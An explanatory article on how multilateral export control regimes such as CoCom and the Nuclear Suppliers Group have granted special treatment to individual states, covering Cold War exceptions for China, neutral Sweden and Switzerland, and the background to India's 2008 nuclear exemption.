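# Exemptions for individual states in multilateral technology control regimes

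## What are technology control regimes, and how can one state be exempted?

A technology control regime is a group of supplier governments that agree on common rules for exporting sensitive technology, which each government applies through its own law. The four current regimes cover nuclear goods, missiles, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms together with related industrial goods. Members write the rules in general terms and do not formally aim them at particular countries. Occasionally, they exempt a named state by agreeing that a common rule will not apply to it, or will apply differently.

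The best-known case is India's. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the following year seven supplier governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on stricter terms for nuclear trade. Their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The group's official history (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026) does not name India, but says that a test by "a non-nuclear-weapon State" demonstrated that a buyer could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Since 1992 the group's main condition for supplying non-nuclear-weapon states has been that they open all their nuclear activities to international inspection. India has never done so, but in September 2008 the members agreed that they could sell to its civilian nuclear programme. To understand how the group could lift its main condition for the country whose test had led to its creation,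 one has to know who makes the rules in such a group and who applies them.

### Dual-use goods and export licences

Much of what the regimes control is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A precision machine tool, for example, can cut parts for a car engine or a missile. Governments rarely want to ban trade in such goods, so they require an export licence, which is official permission to ship a listed item to a particular buyer for a stated use.

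*Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), written for the US Congress, describes two problems that arise when a government controls exports on its own. The buyer may find another supplier or get the original goods through a third country. The government's own exporters also lose the sale to foreign competitors, and the buyer may learn to make the item at home. Common rules reduce both problems as long as the members apply them alike, so every member has a stake in any exception. If one supplier quietly sells to a favoured customer, the others have given up sales without keeping the goods from that customer.

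### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards

The rules on nuclear trade rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and divides states into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the definition that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for its inspections. Five countries qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other state counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons. India's first test came seven years after the cutoff, and India, Pakistan and Israel have all stayed outside the treaty.

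Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Their coverage depends on the type of agreement, as the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* explains. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in the country. The five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily offer certain facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. India, Pakistan and Israel have item-specific agreements, which cover only particular materials and facilities. For 2024, the agency concluded that everything under safeguards in those three countries had stayed in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That finding does not cover facilities outside the agreements.

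The NSG sets a stricter condition for nuclear trade than the treaty does. Under Article III.2 of the treaty, a supplier may send nuclear material or equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards cover the material concerned, so a country can meet this condition and still run a weapons programme elsewhere. Under paragraph 4(a) of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016), suppliers should export listed nuclear items to such a state only when it has a full-scope safeguards agreement in force. India could offer inspections at chosen civilian reactors but could not accept full-scope safeguards and keep its weapons, so any general opening of nuclear trade with India required the NSG to change or waive that condition.

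### CoCom and the four present regimes

Today's regimes are modelled on the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a Cold War body. By January 1950 the United States and eight West European governments had agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and they set up CoCom to manage them. It never had more than 17 members, drawn from NATO plus Japan and Australia, and it closed in March 1994. CoCom also covered exports to China, and it kept its lists secret. It had no treaty. Members had to agree unanimously on each change to the lists, and each then wrote the change into its own law. Later regimes kept these features but dropped CoCom's rule that a member needed the consent of all the others for each shipment of certain highly controlled goods to a proscribed country.

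The NSG now has 48 participating governments. Its Trigger List covers items made specifically for nuclear use, such as reactors and plants for enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce both reactor fuel and material for nuclear weapons. Exporting an item on the list triggers a requirement for safeguards, hence the name. A second list covers dual-use items. The group published its first guidelines in 1978, then did almost nothing until 1991. It adopted the dual-use controls and the full-scope condition together in 1992, partly because one party to the NPT had sought uncontrolled dual-use goods for a secret weapons programme.

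The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in 1987 with seven governments and has 35 partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). It controls missiles, drones and the technology for making them. Category I covers the most sensitive items, including complete systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Partners should apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these items and approve them only rarely. They have more freedom to approve exports of the less sensitive items in Category II.

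The Australia Group dates from 1985, the year after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. It coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons and the materials for making them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods. Each has more than 40 members, and Wassenaar's include the United States and Russia. Wassenaar is the loosest of the arrangements Casey compares. A member may export a controlled item as long as it notifies the others. If another member has already refused the same export, the exporting member must consult that member but may still go ahead.

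None of the four regimes has its own treaty. The NSG's guidelines, for instance, are not legally binding, and participating governments commit to implementing them through national legislation. Each government decides its own licence applications, but a regime can change its rules only by consensus, which means that no member objects. Paragraph 18 of the NSG guidelines requires unanimous consent for any change. A small member therefore cannot veto a particular sale by a large one, but it has the same formal power as the large one to block an exemption.

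### Five routes to special treatment

The most formal route is a named exemption, which the members adopt as a decision about one country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) agreed that its members may transfer Trigger List items to India "notwithstanding" the full-scope safeguards condition, for peaceful purposes and for use in safeguarded civil facilities. The 2016 text of the guidelines still contains that condition and does not mention India.

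Grandfathering allows supply to continue under a contract or agreement made before the rule that would forbid it, without a decision about any particular country. When the NSG adopted the full-scope condition, it exempted agreements drawn up on or before 3 April 1992. For governments that adhered later, the cutoff is the date they adhered. China joined in 2004, so a Chinese supply contract from 2003 would be exempt. The goods must still be under safeguards, and suppliers undertake to bring such agreements under the full condition as early as they can. Any dispute is then about what the old agreement covered, and the other suppliers may never have seen it.

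A one-off approval allows a single shipment and leaves the rule in force for the next one. CoCom called this a "general exception" and required unanimous consent for it. Casey recounts that the United States applied for more of these exceptions than any other member and also vetoed more of them, and that its partners noticed. The NSG has a narrow version. In exceptional cases, a supplier may send Trigger List items to a country without full-scope safeguards if they are essential for the safe operation of an existing safeguarded facility. The supplier makes this decision itself and informs the other suppliers.

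A cooperating state is a country outside a regime that applies similar controls and receives easier access in return. CoCom had such arrangements with neutral European governments. The United States made a comparable offer in 2022, outside the four regimes: countries that adopted export restrictions on Russia substantially like its own would be exempt from its new licensing requirements for items produced on their territory. Adopting a regime's rules without such an arrangement does not bring easier access. A government can declare that it will follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, but the group states that this brings no rights or privileges.

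Finally, a member can reinterpret a rule by itself, announcing that it will apply the same text differently. Such a reinterpretation names no country, even when a particular buyer is waiting for it. From 2017 the United States asked its MTCR partners to relax the treatment of some large drones. Two years of talks produced no agreement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones*. In July 2020 the White House announced that it would treat selected Category I drones, all slower than 800 kilometres an hour, as Category II. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began to review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. This cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 drones, according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025).

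### Membership and ordinary licences

None of these routes makes a country a member. Members take part in decisions and can block them, whereas India's 2008 exemption provides only for consultations with the NSG's chair about changes to the guidelines. Members must still follow the rules. The NSG applies its guidelines to sales between its own members, who give the same assurances as outsiders do. When deciding whether to admit a country, members should consider factors including whether it can supply controlled items, has a working system of export controls, and belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty. India has also sought membership but has not obtained it.

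An exemption from a regime's rule comes before the licence. It removes a reason for refusal, but each exporting government must still approve the sale under its own law. It also creates no duty to sell. Under the 2008 decision on India, for example, governments "may transfer" the items it covers, but they don't have to. An ordinary licence involves no special treatment, because officials apply the existing rule to one transaction. The country groups in US export rules, which now help to determine who can buy AI chips, may heavily favour one destination over another, but they are not regime exemptions because they are one government's rules and other suppliers have not agreed to them.

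### Why a bilateral deal cannot bind a regime

Suppose that an NSG member signs an agreement promising reactors to a country that has not accepted full-scope safeguards. The agreement binds only those two governments. It cannot change the guidelines, which requires the consent of all 48 participants, and it gives the other 47 no reason to change their own licensing. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the supplier could perhaps go ahead anyway if its own law allowed. But it would be breaking a rule that it presumably wants others to keep, and other suppliers could cite the precedent to justify exceptions for their own favoured customers. When the United States and India announced their plans for civil nuclear cooperation in July 2005, the question therefore went to the NSG, which took three years to settle it.

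However, the members are only formally equal. Consensus requires only that nobody objects, and objecting to a powerful government has consequences. The sponsor, the government that negotiates a state's special treatment and persuades the other suppliers to accept it, can write the proposal itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the proposal before the members in Vienna in September 2008 was a US draft. The sponsor can also put pressure on members that have doubts. The peace organisation WILPF complained of "strong-arm pressure" by the United States on six governments that had spoken against the India exemption. WILPF deplored the decision, and its
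 description reflects that, but US diplomacy at the time was intense by any account. Members also have a commercial reason to agree, because a named exemption opens the state's market to all of them and not just to the sponsor.

A dominant supplier also has leverage because it may be able to do without the others. If it makes most of the goods in question, its partners can do little to keep them from the buyer by refusing to sell. The drone case shows the strength and limits of this position. The United States could change its own practice, but it could not get its partners to change the MTCR's rules. It had met similar resistance in CoCom. Washington at many points favoured a total embargo on the Soviet bloc, and the West European members accepted a broad one after the Korean War broke out in 1950. By the mid-1950s they were pressing to release goods from control, and CoCom began to do so.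 They relied on trade with the East far more than the Americans did, so the embargo cost them more.

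## How did Cold War export controls make special arrangements for individual countries?

CoCom's members could loosen their embargo by taking an item off the lists, but that released it to every communist buyer. They could also approve a single sale as an exception or give one country its own rules, as they did with China for much of CoCom's history. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral and not targets of the embargo, but they posed a separate problem because they made many of the goods that CoCom's members refused to sell and could resell what they had bought from those members. The United States dealt with each of them privately.

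### How an exception worked

By the 1970s CoCom had separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. Members rarely argued about weapons or reactors, and most of their work concerned the industrial goods. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) explained to the US Congress how a company could still sell an industrial product that was under embargo.

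A company first applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it submitted a request to CoCom, whose delegates met every week in Paris. The other governments then reviewed the case at home. American officials, for example, looked at what the item could do, who would use it and for what purpose, and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. The governments had 18 days to recommend full approval, partial approval or refusal. If they had not decided by then, the deadline was extended by two weeks, and after that the requesting government could extend it a week at a time. Any member could stop the sale by objecting.

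CoCom members approved most requests for exceptions. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up more than half of it. About half of all requests came from the United States, probably because American firms led the world in computers and were sometimes the only supplier.

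Delay was a more common obstacle than refusal. In Washington, officials from five departments had to agree on each request, and disagreements went to their superiors. The US government often missed the 18-day deadline, and congressional auditors found that some officials involved did not know it existed. Other members suspected that the Americans were stalling to help their own companies, although some came to blame the bureaucracy.

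The approval rate also leaves out the hardest cases. Governments often kept these from CoCom, either deciding they did not need to ask or raising them directly with other governments at a high level. Britain did this when it first proposed selling Harrier fighter jets to China. A government could also declare a "national interest exception" and proceed with a sale CoCom had refused. According to a State Department official, this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years.

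CoCom members negotiated how much an exporting government had to prove. CoCom's *The Review of the Strategic Export Controls* (1959) contains the minutes of a meeting at which delegates debated one paragraph of the procedure. Britain wanted a government to be able to submit certain exports when it was itself "satisfied" that they were "of no consequence from a security point of view". The US delegate complained that the British text no longer required the exporting government to demonstrate this to the committee. The chairman proposed a compromise that kept the British sentence. All the delegations present accepted it, the American one subject to approval from home.

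### China's treatment before 1980

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a special China Committee and restricted trade with China more severely than trade with the Soviet Union. Officials called this gap the "China differential". The members dropped it in 1957 but created another in the late 1960s, which *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) describes using Japanese, American, Chinese, British and French sources. This time the members simplified the licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China, hoping to hinder China's nuclear weapons tests.

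The United States wanted to go further and keep all CoCom-controlled computers out of China, arguing that the machines could improve the yield of warheads and the accuracy of missiles. Japan told the State Department in October 1968 that stricter controls on computers for China were unacceptable. A month later Britain proposed relaxing the controls on computers not meant for weapons or space work, and the US delegate objected. Both countries had growing computer industries that needed foreign customers. In 1972 a Japanese manufacturer suggested that the prime minister, Tanaka Kakuei, take computers to China as gifts. Tanaka's government liked the idea but could not get it through CoCom, because the differential ruled out even the less sophisticated machines.

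American officials gradually concluded that the differential hurt their own exporters most. The State Department pointed out in March 1972 that the embargo covered the more advanced American computers, aircraft electronics and communications equipment, but not simpler foreign products. President Nixon, who had lifted the separate US embargo on China in 1971, ordered in March 1974 that American restrictions on computer exports to China be identical to those for the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. By March 1975, CoCom's members had removed 41 of the 42 items from the differential, leaving only computers.

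China still faced an embargo with exceptions when it was treated the same as the Soviet Union. When Deng Xiaoping, then a vice premier, complained about the restrictions in December 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told him that neither China nor the Soviet Union could have an American computer capable of ten million operations a second.

### The Cyber 172

In February 1974 the French subsidiary of Control Data Corporation (CDC), an American computer maker, joined with a French oil-survey company to offer China a Cyber computer. It would process seismic data to help geologists look for oil under the seabed. CDC's Canadian subsidiary was trying to sell China the same product. After six months the Chinese signed a $6.7 million contract with the French side, and the Canadian talks broke down.

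The French subsidiary applied for a US licence through its American parent in May 1975, and US officials put the application on hold. They treated Burroughs, another American manufacturer, more harshly. In September they refused to let it sell China the B-7700, a computer about as sophisticated as the Cyber 172. According to Gong, the machines' intended uses explain the difference. The B-7700 had many possible uses, including hydraulic engineering and metallurgy, so the Americans wanted strict on-site checks to make sure nobody used it for military work. China would not accept them. The Cyber 172 was only for seismic data, and such checks seemed unnecessary at first.

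The French government pressed for a decision in September 1975, but the safeguards were still unsettled. (Safeguards here meant any arrangement to keep a computer on civilian work, not IAEA safeguards.) The Chinese importer declined to tell the Americans who would use the computer and for what. US officials explained that they asked this of all buyers. The State Department eventually gave up the formal end-user statement and the stricter procedures it applied to the Soviet Union, and accepted a letter containing most of the information. In October 1975, the CIA reported that China's own computers were only as effective as American ones from ten years earlier, and that China was refusing on-site inspections.

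In March 1976 the Commerce Department announced its terms, which were harsher than CDC had expected. They included restrictions on the computer's use at the seismic data centre for at least three years after installation, which the Chinese importer would never have accepted. Two months later CDC instead proposed a technical service agreement under which one person would work at the site for 18 months and might make further visits. The Chinese agreed in principle, but they did not give the technician unrestricted access to the computer.

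This satisfied the US government. On 20 October 1976 the Commerce Department approved the sale, and the American delegate in Paris withdrew the objection to France's request. Mao Zedong had died the month before, and senior US officials described the approval as a gesture of support for his successors. CDC delivered the machine in September 1979, more than four years after the application. It was far larger and more powerful than any computer a capitalist company had previously sold to China.

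The technician was a clever solution because China could regard him as part of the after-sales service while Washington counted him as a safeguard. But the safeguard was weak, since the technician would be there under a contract with the seller, could not see everything and would leave after a year and a half. Many people in the trade doubted that even stricter arrangements worked. European businessmen told the Office of Technology Assessment that it was hard to detect whether a computer had been diverted to military use and hard to act against a communist buyer who broke a signed promise. An American official said that receiving end-use letters "makes us feel good" but conceded that they might have limited effect.

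### Competition among the suppliers

Encouraged by the Cyber 172 case, France sought to sell more computers to China. In 1976 it asked CoCom to approve five sales, while Britain asked for one. British companies were losing patience, and in October 1977 Ralph Murray, a governor of the BBC, warned the State Department that disagreements over China controls would cause friction between Britain and the United States. In 1978 China's foreign trade ministry planned to exploit the conflict between the US government and American businesses that wanted to sell to China. Other things being equal, it also planned to buy from countries with which China had diplomatic relations, which did not yet include the United States.

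The suppliers also fought over who had the right to ask for an exception. In July 1978 the United States applied to CoCom on behalf of IBM, which wanted to sell a computer to a factory in Shenyang. Nobody seems to have had a serious security objection to the sale, but Japan argued that it should be the one to apply, because IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine and the main parts came from outside the United States. West Germany, which had had similar trouble with IBM, supported Japan. The United States withdrew the request, Japan submitted it instead, and CoCom approved it.

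Each approval made the next refusal harder to defend. When West Germany asked in November 1978 to sell Siemens computers to Chinese universities, Japan reluctantly agreed because it could find no compelling reason to oppose the sale. French officials accused other members of blocking sales of products they could not yet make themselves, then changing their minds once they could. The State Department decided in February 1979 that allies wanting to sell sensitive items to China should approach Washington directly "at the highest political level". It did not want CoCom or NATO to discuss any special arrangement for China. Japanese officials complained that the United States and Britain were putting their diplomacy ahead of CoCom's procedures, but decided to accept this calmly.

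Competition alone could not loosen the rules, however, because the United States had a veto and was willing to use it. Presidents Ford and Carter applied the same terms to China and the Soviet Union as long as they hoped to preserve détente with Moscow, even though allies and American companies were pushing for more sales. The larger concessions came when the US government changed its view of China.

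### The preference of 1980

The United States established diplomatic relations with China in January 1979. Carter promised Deng that China could obtain advanced computers if the Commerce Department certified that they were for civilian use only. He also proposed long-term leases to avoid the strict controls on sales. In August, Vice President Walter Mondale told Chinese leaders that the United States would ease its export controls. Belgium had already informally suggested a new differential within CoCom, this time in China's favour.

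American officials found a precedent for China in Poland. In 1957 CoCom had adopted a special procedure for approving exports of industrial-list items to Poland, and in 1978 the United States had proposed something similar for Romania. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the Polish procedure could work for China because it followed CoCom's existing rules and kept the review of each sale. Sikora (2018) also uses Poland to illustrate the American policy of granting exceptions for dual-use goods to members of the Soviet bloc.

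In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, written in December 1979, Vance said he wanted to avoid a cumbersome separate list for China. He preferred Belgium's approach, under which members could approve exceptions on the basis of "the current situation in China". He would allow no exports for military use, and none for civilian use where diversion might threaten international stability. But he thought CoCom had to change its procedures somewhat to remain viable, given pressure from the allies and the exports to China that Washington had already approved. He wanted to wait until Congress had passed a trade agreement with China before acting.

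Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979. In February 1980, Richard Holbrooke, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, urged Secretary of State Cyrus Vance in *Technology Transfers and Military Sales to China* to put a formal proposal on China to CoCom, modeled on the procedure for Poland. France would have preferred an informal arrangement. Holbrooke and two colleagues wrote that the Polish procedure "nominally" existed, which suggests that they valued it mainly as a precedent. Holbrooke added that his proposals mostly formalized earlier decisions. The plan therefore predated the invasion, although the invasion made it much easier for CoCom's members to agree.

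The United States submitted its proposal for easier treatment of exports to China in March 1980. Norway and the Netherlands quickly supported it at a meeting on 15 April. France asked for more discussion and also asked the United States to approve three sales to China that it had been holding up. Over the next few weeks, Japan called for careful safeguards, while France wanted the easier treatment to cover technology as well as equipment. Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that it apply to China alone and set no precedent for other destinations.

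In 1979, West German officials told the US Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom might fall apart if it favoured China, because its members had to treat all communist countries equally for it to remain viable. They also objected to easier terms for Eastern European states like Romania, since technology sent there could end up in the Soviet Union. French officials thought that favouring China would make a mockery of the security interests that CoCom was supposed to protect. CoCom did go on to favour China, and it survived until 1994. Limiting the preference to China met at least part of the German objection, because China was hostile to the Soviet Union and unlikely to pass technology on to it.

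### The Green Line

The 1980 decision made members more willing to grant exceptions for China, but governments still had to ask for them. By 1985 CoCom sorted industrial goods into several levels of control, as the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* sets out. Sales of the most advanced items needed unanimous approval. For less advanced items, members had to notify CoCom 30 days before shipping, and at the lowest level each government could decide for itself and report the figures afterwards. At the end of 1985 the members changed the rule for China by moving a range of equipment in 27 categories to this lowest level. A government could then approve the sale of a computer or instrument to China without consulting the other members, as long as the item stayed below the agreed technical limits.

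Officials called the threshold the "China Green Line". According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), it was the one notable change to CoCom's list of target countries since the organisation began, and the United States had initiated it. The members had stopped approving general exceptions for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, which further widened the gap in how CoCom treated the two countries.

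Opinions about military risk had changed too. In 1968 the United States had objected to computers for China because they could help it build better missiles. President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, later recommended approving a computer for China that might help calculate missile trajectories. He wrote that this "hardly compromises our own strategic interests", since China's missiles helped to deter the Soviet Union. He argued that officials could not carry out the president's policy of liberalising exports to China if they rejected every request of potential military value.

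China's preferential treatment became less valuable once other countries got similar treatment. In June 1990, CoCom agreed to ease some controls for Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland and began to replace its industrial list with a shorter one. According to a 1992 Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) briefing, the new list had partly eroded China's advantage, and the United States now wanted to eliminate it by giving the former Soviet republics better terms. British officials considered the proposal political, with no strategic basis. They also opposed it because Hong Kong would pass to China in 1997, and they feared that other members would apply China's controls to the territory. They planned to contest the proposal, but not to insist if nobody supported them.

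### Sweden and Switzerland

Neutral states had to be persuaded to restrict their own trade, because CoCom's European members were unwilling to embargo goods that the Soviet bloc could buy from Sweden or Switzerland. Both countries could have joined CoCom but refused, saying that membership was incompatible with neutrality. The solution, according to *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019), was for both to apply similar controls without admitting it.

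Sweden promised in October 1950 that it would prevent the re-export of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted Sweden to limit sales of its own products, and delayed and reduced shipments of materials that Sweden needed. In June 1951 the American ambassador, Walton Butterworth, reached an unofficial agreement with Dag Hammarskjöld, a senior Swedish official who later became UN secretary-general. Sweden gave general assurances that it would not re-export American strategic goods to the East and would avoid selling its own there if possible. The government told Swedish companies to refuse orders for goods on CoCom's lists unless it had approved the sale. Companies were to hide the reason from customers and blame a lack of raw materials or production capacity.

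Switzerland offered to hold its strategic exports to a "normal" level, roughly that of 1949–1950. This satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which blocked many Swiss purchases of essential American goods. In July 1951 an American delegation under Harold Linder went to Bern to negotiate. The offer under discussion allowed small quotas for new orders, including about $125,000 in nuclear-related items and $1 million in embargoed goods that Switzerland did not produce, according to a telegram from the American minister in Bern, Patterson (1951).

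Linder's own report of the talks is in another telegram, *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State* (Patterson, 1951). He calculated that the Swiss version of "normal trade" would let 1951 exports reach double the 1949–1950 level, so any later reduction would start from an abnormally high figure. He also complained that the Swiss had provided statistics for only part of the embargo list. He wanted no quotas, although the Americans were prepared to make some allowance for existing commitments. The Swiss called an embargo "impossible". One of them then asked what would happen to the American export licences that Switzerland was waiting for, and Linder said he could not possibly recommend them under the circumstances. The meeting broke up, but later that day the Swiss suggested another for the next morning, and the Americans concluded that their firmness had shaken the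 Swiss.

The two sides reached the Hotz–Linder agreement later in July. Switzerland promised to reduce exports of many strategic goods to an "essential" level, which was still slightly more than CoCom's members allowed themselves. The agreement was oral, which let the Swiss maintain that their export policy was their own. They had warned in 1949 that if the public learned of such talks, they would have to flatly deny that they intended to cooperate. The Americans did not mind how the neutrals described their policies, as they cared more about what the neutrals did.

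The neutrals gave in partly because of pressure, but also because many of their officials and businessmen feared the Soviet Union and did not want to help it. Staying outside CoCom put them at a disadvantage, however. Denmark, as a member, could join other small countries in blocking American proposals and kept a relatively independent trade policy, while Sweden negotiated alone and had to keep proving that it was trustworthy. Some Poles remarked that the Swedes were more Catholic than the Pope after failing to buy ball bearings from Sweden and then obtaining them from NATO countries.

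The neutrals kept much of their eastern trade, partly because their controls were looser than CoCom's. They supplied about half of all non-communist exports to socialist Europe during the Korean War and still supplied nearly 40 per cent at the end of the 1950s. Switzerland ended the Hotz–Linder agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had relaxed its own embargo, but continued to restrict strategic exports.

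Yugoslavia got easier access for purely political reasons. It was communist but had broken with the Soviet bloc in 1948, and Western governments wanted to strengthen it against a Soviet attack. At first CoCom's members treated it like Austria and Finland, which could buy what they needed for normal peacetime use, subject to close scrutiny. In 1951 the United States, Britain and France removed most of their remaining restrictions on Yugoslavia, and CoCom stopped requiring members to report their strategic exports there.

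### The 5(k) agreements

In the 1980s the United States turned these private understandings into a published offer. More countries could now make advanced goods, so CoCom had to either stop controlling those goods or bring the new producers into its system. A 1985 amendment to section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act extended some of the licensing privileges of CoCom members to countries that agreed to comparable controls. This was an early version of the US offer in 2022 to countries that matched its restrictions on Russia.

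CoCom named five things a cooperating country should do: issue documents certifying imports and verifying delivery, control the re-export of goods from CoCom countries, control its own exports of the same kinds of goods, help with checks before licensing and after shipment, and cooperate on enforcement, including in free-trade zones. American officials granted privileges one by one as a country made progress. One privilege guaranteed a decision on most licence applications within 15 working days, or 30 if officials needed more time. Another let buyers re-export goods below the Green Line to China without US permission.

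By December 1990 Switzerland and Finland had received eight of the nine available privileges, Austria four, Sweden three and Singapore two. South Korea had signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and the country had not yet received any benefits. The ninth privilege, which would have removed nearly all licensing for trade among CoCom members, was not yet in force for any country.

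The National Academies found that only a few of the privileges offered to cooperating countries were worth much, because most of these countries could already get American licences without great trouble. They noted a larger benefit in the law, which barred most national security controls on exports to CoCom and 5(k) countries, except for supercomputers, sensitive nuclear uses and eavesdropping devices. But the government had not certified any country as meeting the standard. Most other CoCom members rarely restricted dual-use exports to countries outside the communist bloc, so they could not offer easier treatment, and countries that declined to cooperate faced no real penalty. Some members also disliked asking other governments to enforce CoCom's rules and were reluctant to negotiate.

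### How much got through

The Office of Technology Assessment thought that secret exports undoubtedly leaked through CoCom's controls, but that nobody could say how many. The best evidence of diversion concerns the neutral countries, where American officials followed particular shipments.

Finland seems to have been among the most reliable countries, even though it had no agreement with the United States. American diplomats worked closely with Finnish officials and industrialists, and a committee in Helsinki monitored shipments from the United States. In early 1950 the Americans told CoCom that they had found no evidence that anyone had diverted US strategic goods sold to Finland. The Finns also had a financial motive to cooperate, because they paid for Western components in hard currency but received only non-convertible roubles for their exports to the Soviet Union. But they refused to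 stop selling their own strategic goods, such as tankers and copper. Austria had a similar committee and cooperated informally until December 1955, when it liberalised its trade and could no longer monitor imports and exports closely.

The results in Sweden and Switzerland were more mixed. Czechoslovakia tried hard in the early 1950s to use both countries to obtain goods that CoCom members would no longer sell it. In 1960 and 1961 American officials were still complaining to CoCom that companies were re-exporting goods from Sweden to the Soviet bloc, including embargoed US electronics. The CIA's *Switzerland* lists as a strength of the Swiss system that the government prohibited re-export whenever the supplying country had asked for a Swiss import certificate. The system had a gap when the supplier had not asked, because Switzerland could then stop a particularly sensitive item but did not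 have to.

Members of CoCom also caused serious leaks. In 1972 a French company bypassed CoCom by selling China a missile-tracking camera system through a Swiss subsidiary. France also sold Poland semiconductor technology, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought had probably already helped the Soviet Union make semiconductors. In the 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg illegally sold the Soviet Union high-precision milling machines. That scandal led CoCom's members to question one another's commitment, and in 1988 they set up a working group to bring their licensing and enforcement up to a common standard.

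## How did India win its nuclear exemption?

India's exemption reversed a policy that the United States had spent thirty years building, at first alone and then with the other suppliers. The policy grew out of a dispute over fuel for one Indian power station.

### From Tarapur to the 1998 tests

In 1963 the United States agreed to help India build two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and to supply the enriched uranium to run them for thirty years. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and accepted safeguards at the site. It did not have to open its other facilities to inspection, because the United States did not yet require this of its customers.

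The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear explosion came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur. India called the explosion peaceful, but the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes it as a breach of India's promises to Canada and the United States. Washington nevertheless kept sending fuel to Tarapur for several more years. In 1978, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required full-scope safeguards in any non-nuclear-weapon state that bought American reactors or fuel and gave existing customers two years to comply.

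India refused to accept full-scope safeguards, arguing that Washington could not add a condition to an agreement it had signed fifteen years earlier. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear exports, turned down two shipments of fuel for Tarapur. President Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipments, but the Senate let them go ahead by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the two governments settled the dispute by agreeing that France, which did not then insist on full-scope safeguards, would supply the fuel instead, so India did not have to change its policy.

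Varadarajan recounts in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* that the United States closed this gap in 1992, when the other suppliers adopted the same condition at a meeting in Warsaw. India kept its weapons programme. It tested again in May 1998 and soon afterwards declared a voluntary moratorium on testing.

Russia kept some trade going. It had agreed before 1992 to build two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, and it went ahead with them despite American pressure, according to Raman's Strategic Analysis' *International Terrorism Monitor*. It also sent fuel to Tarapur in 2001 and 2006, citing the guidelines' exception for safety. Kimball (2008), in *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, called these shipments "blatant disregard" for the rules. (Daryl Kimball ran the Arms Control Association,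 which campaigned against the India deal.)

By 2005 the condition had been in force for 13 years without persuading India to give up anything. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, concluded that it had turned from an inducement into a punishment. The suppliers had wanted to tempt India, Pakistan and Israel to disarm, or to deter others from following them, and none of the three was going to disarm. Blix thought the suppliers might achieve more by dropping the condition. Phil Goff, New Zealand's disarmament minister, put the opposing case to the American ambassador in August 2008, according to a leaked US report in Scoop's *Cablegate*. He noted that other countries had given up nuclear programmes and signed the treaty, so there was a risk of a double standard if India got something without meeting the same criteria. When the suppliers met, one side was still arguing about the condition's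 effect on India and the other about an exception's effect on other countries.

### What Washington and New Delhi wanted

On 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced their plan in a joint statement. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to "work with friends and allies to adjust international regimes" to allow full civil nuclear trade with India. Among other things, Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards and continue India's moratorium on nuclear tests.

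The Bush administration said the deal would bring India into the "nonproliferation mainstream", a phrase Gregory Schulte put in the title of his speech (*US Ambassador Gregory L. Schulte remarks on nuclear cooperation with India*, 2008). The administration also spoke of a strategic partnership, which many understood to mean a counterweight to China. American companies hoped to sell India reactors.

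India's ministers stressed energy. Pranab Mukherjee, the external affairs minister, called the suppliers' eventual decision "a major landmark in our quest for energy security", according to the Indian Embassy in Washington. Singh also cared about status, and said the decision marked the end of India's "decades-long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". India wanted these benefits without giving up its weapons or making a binding promise not to test, and most of the later bargaining was about that promise.

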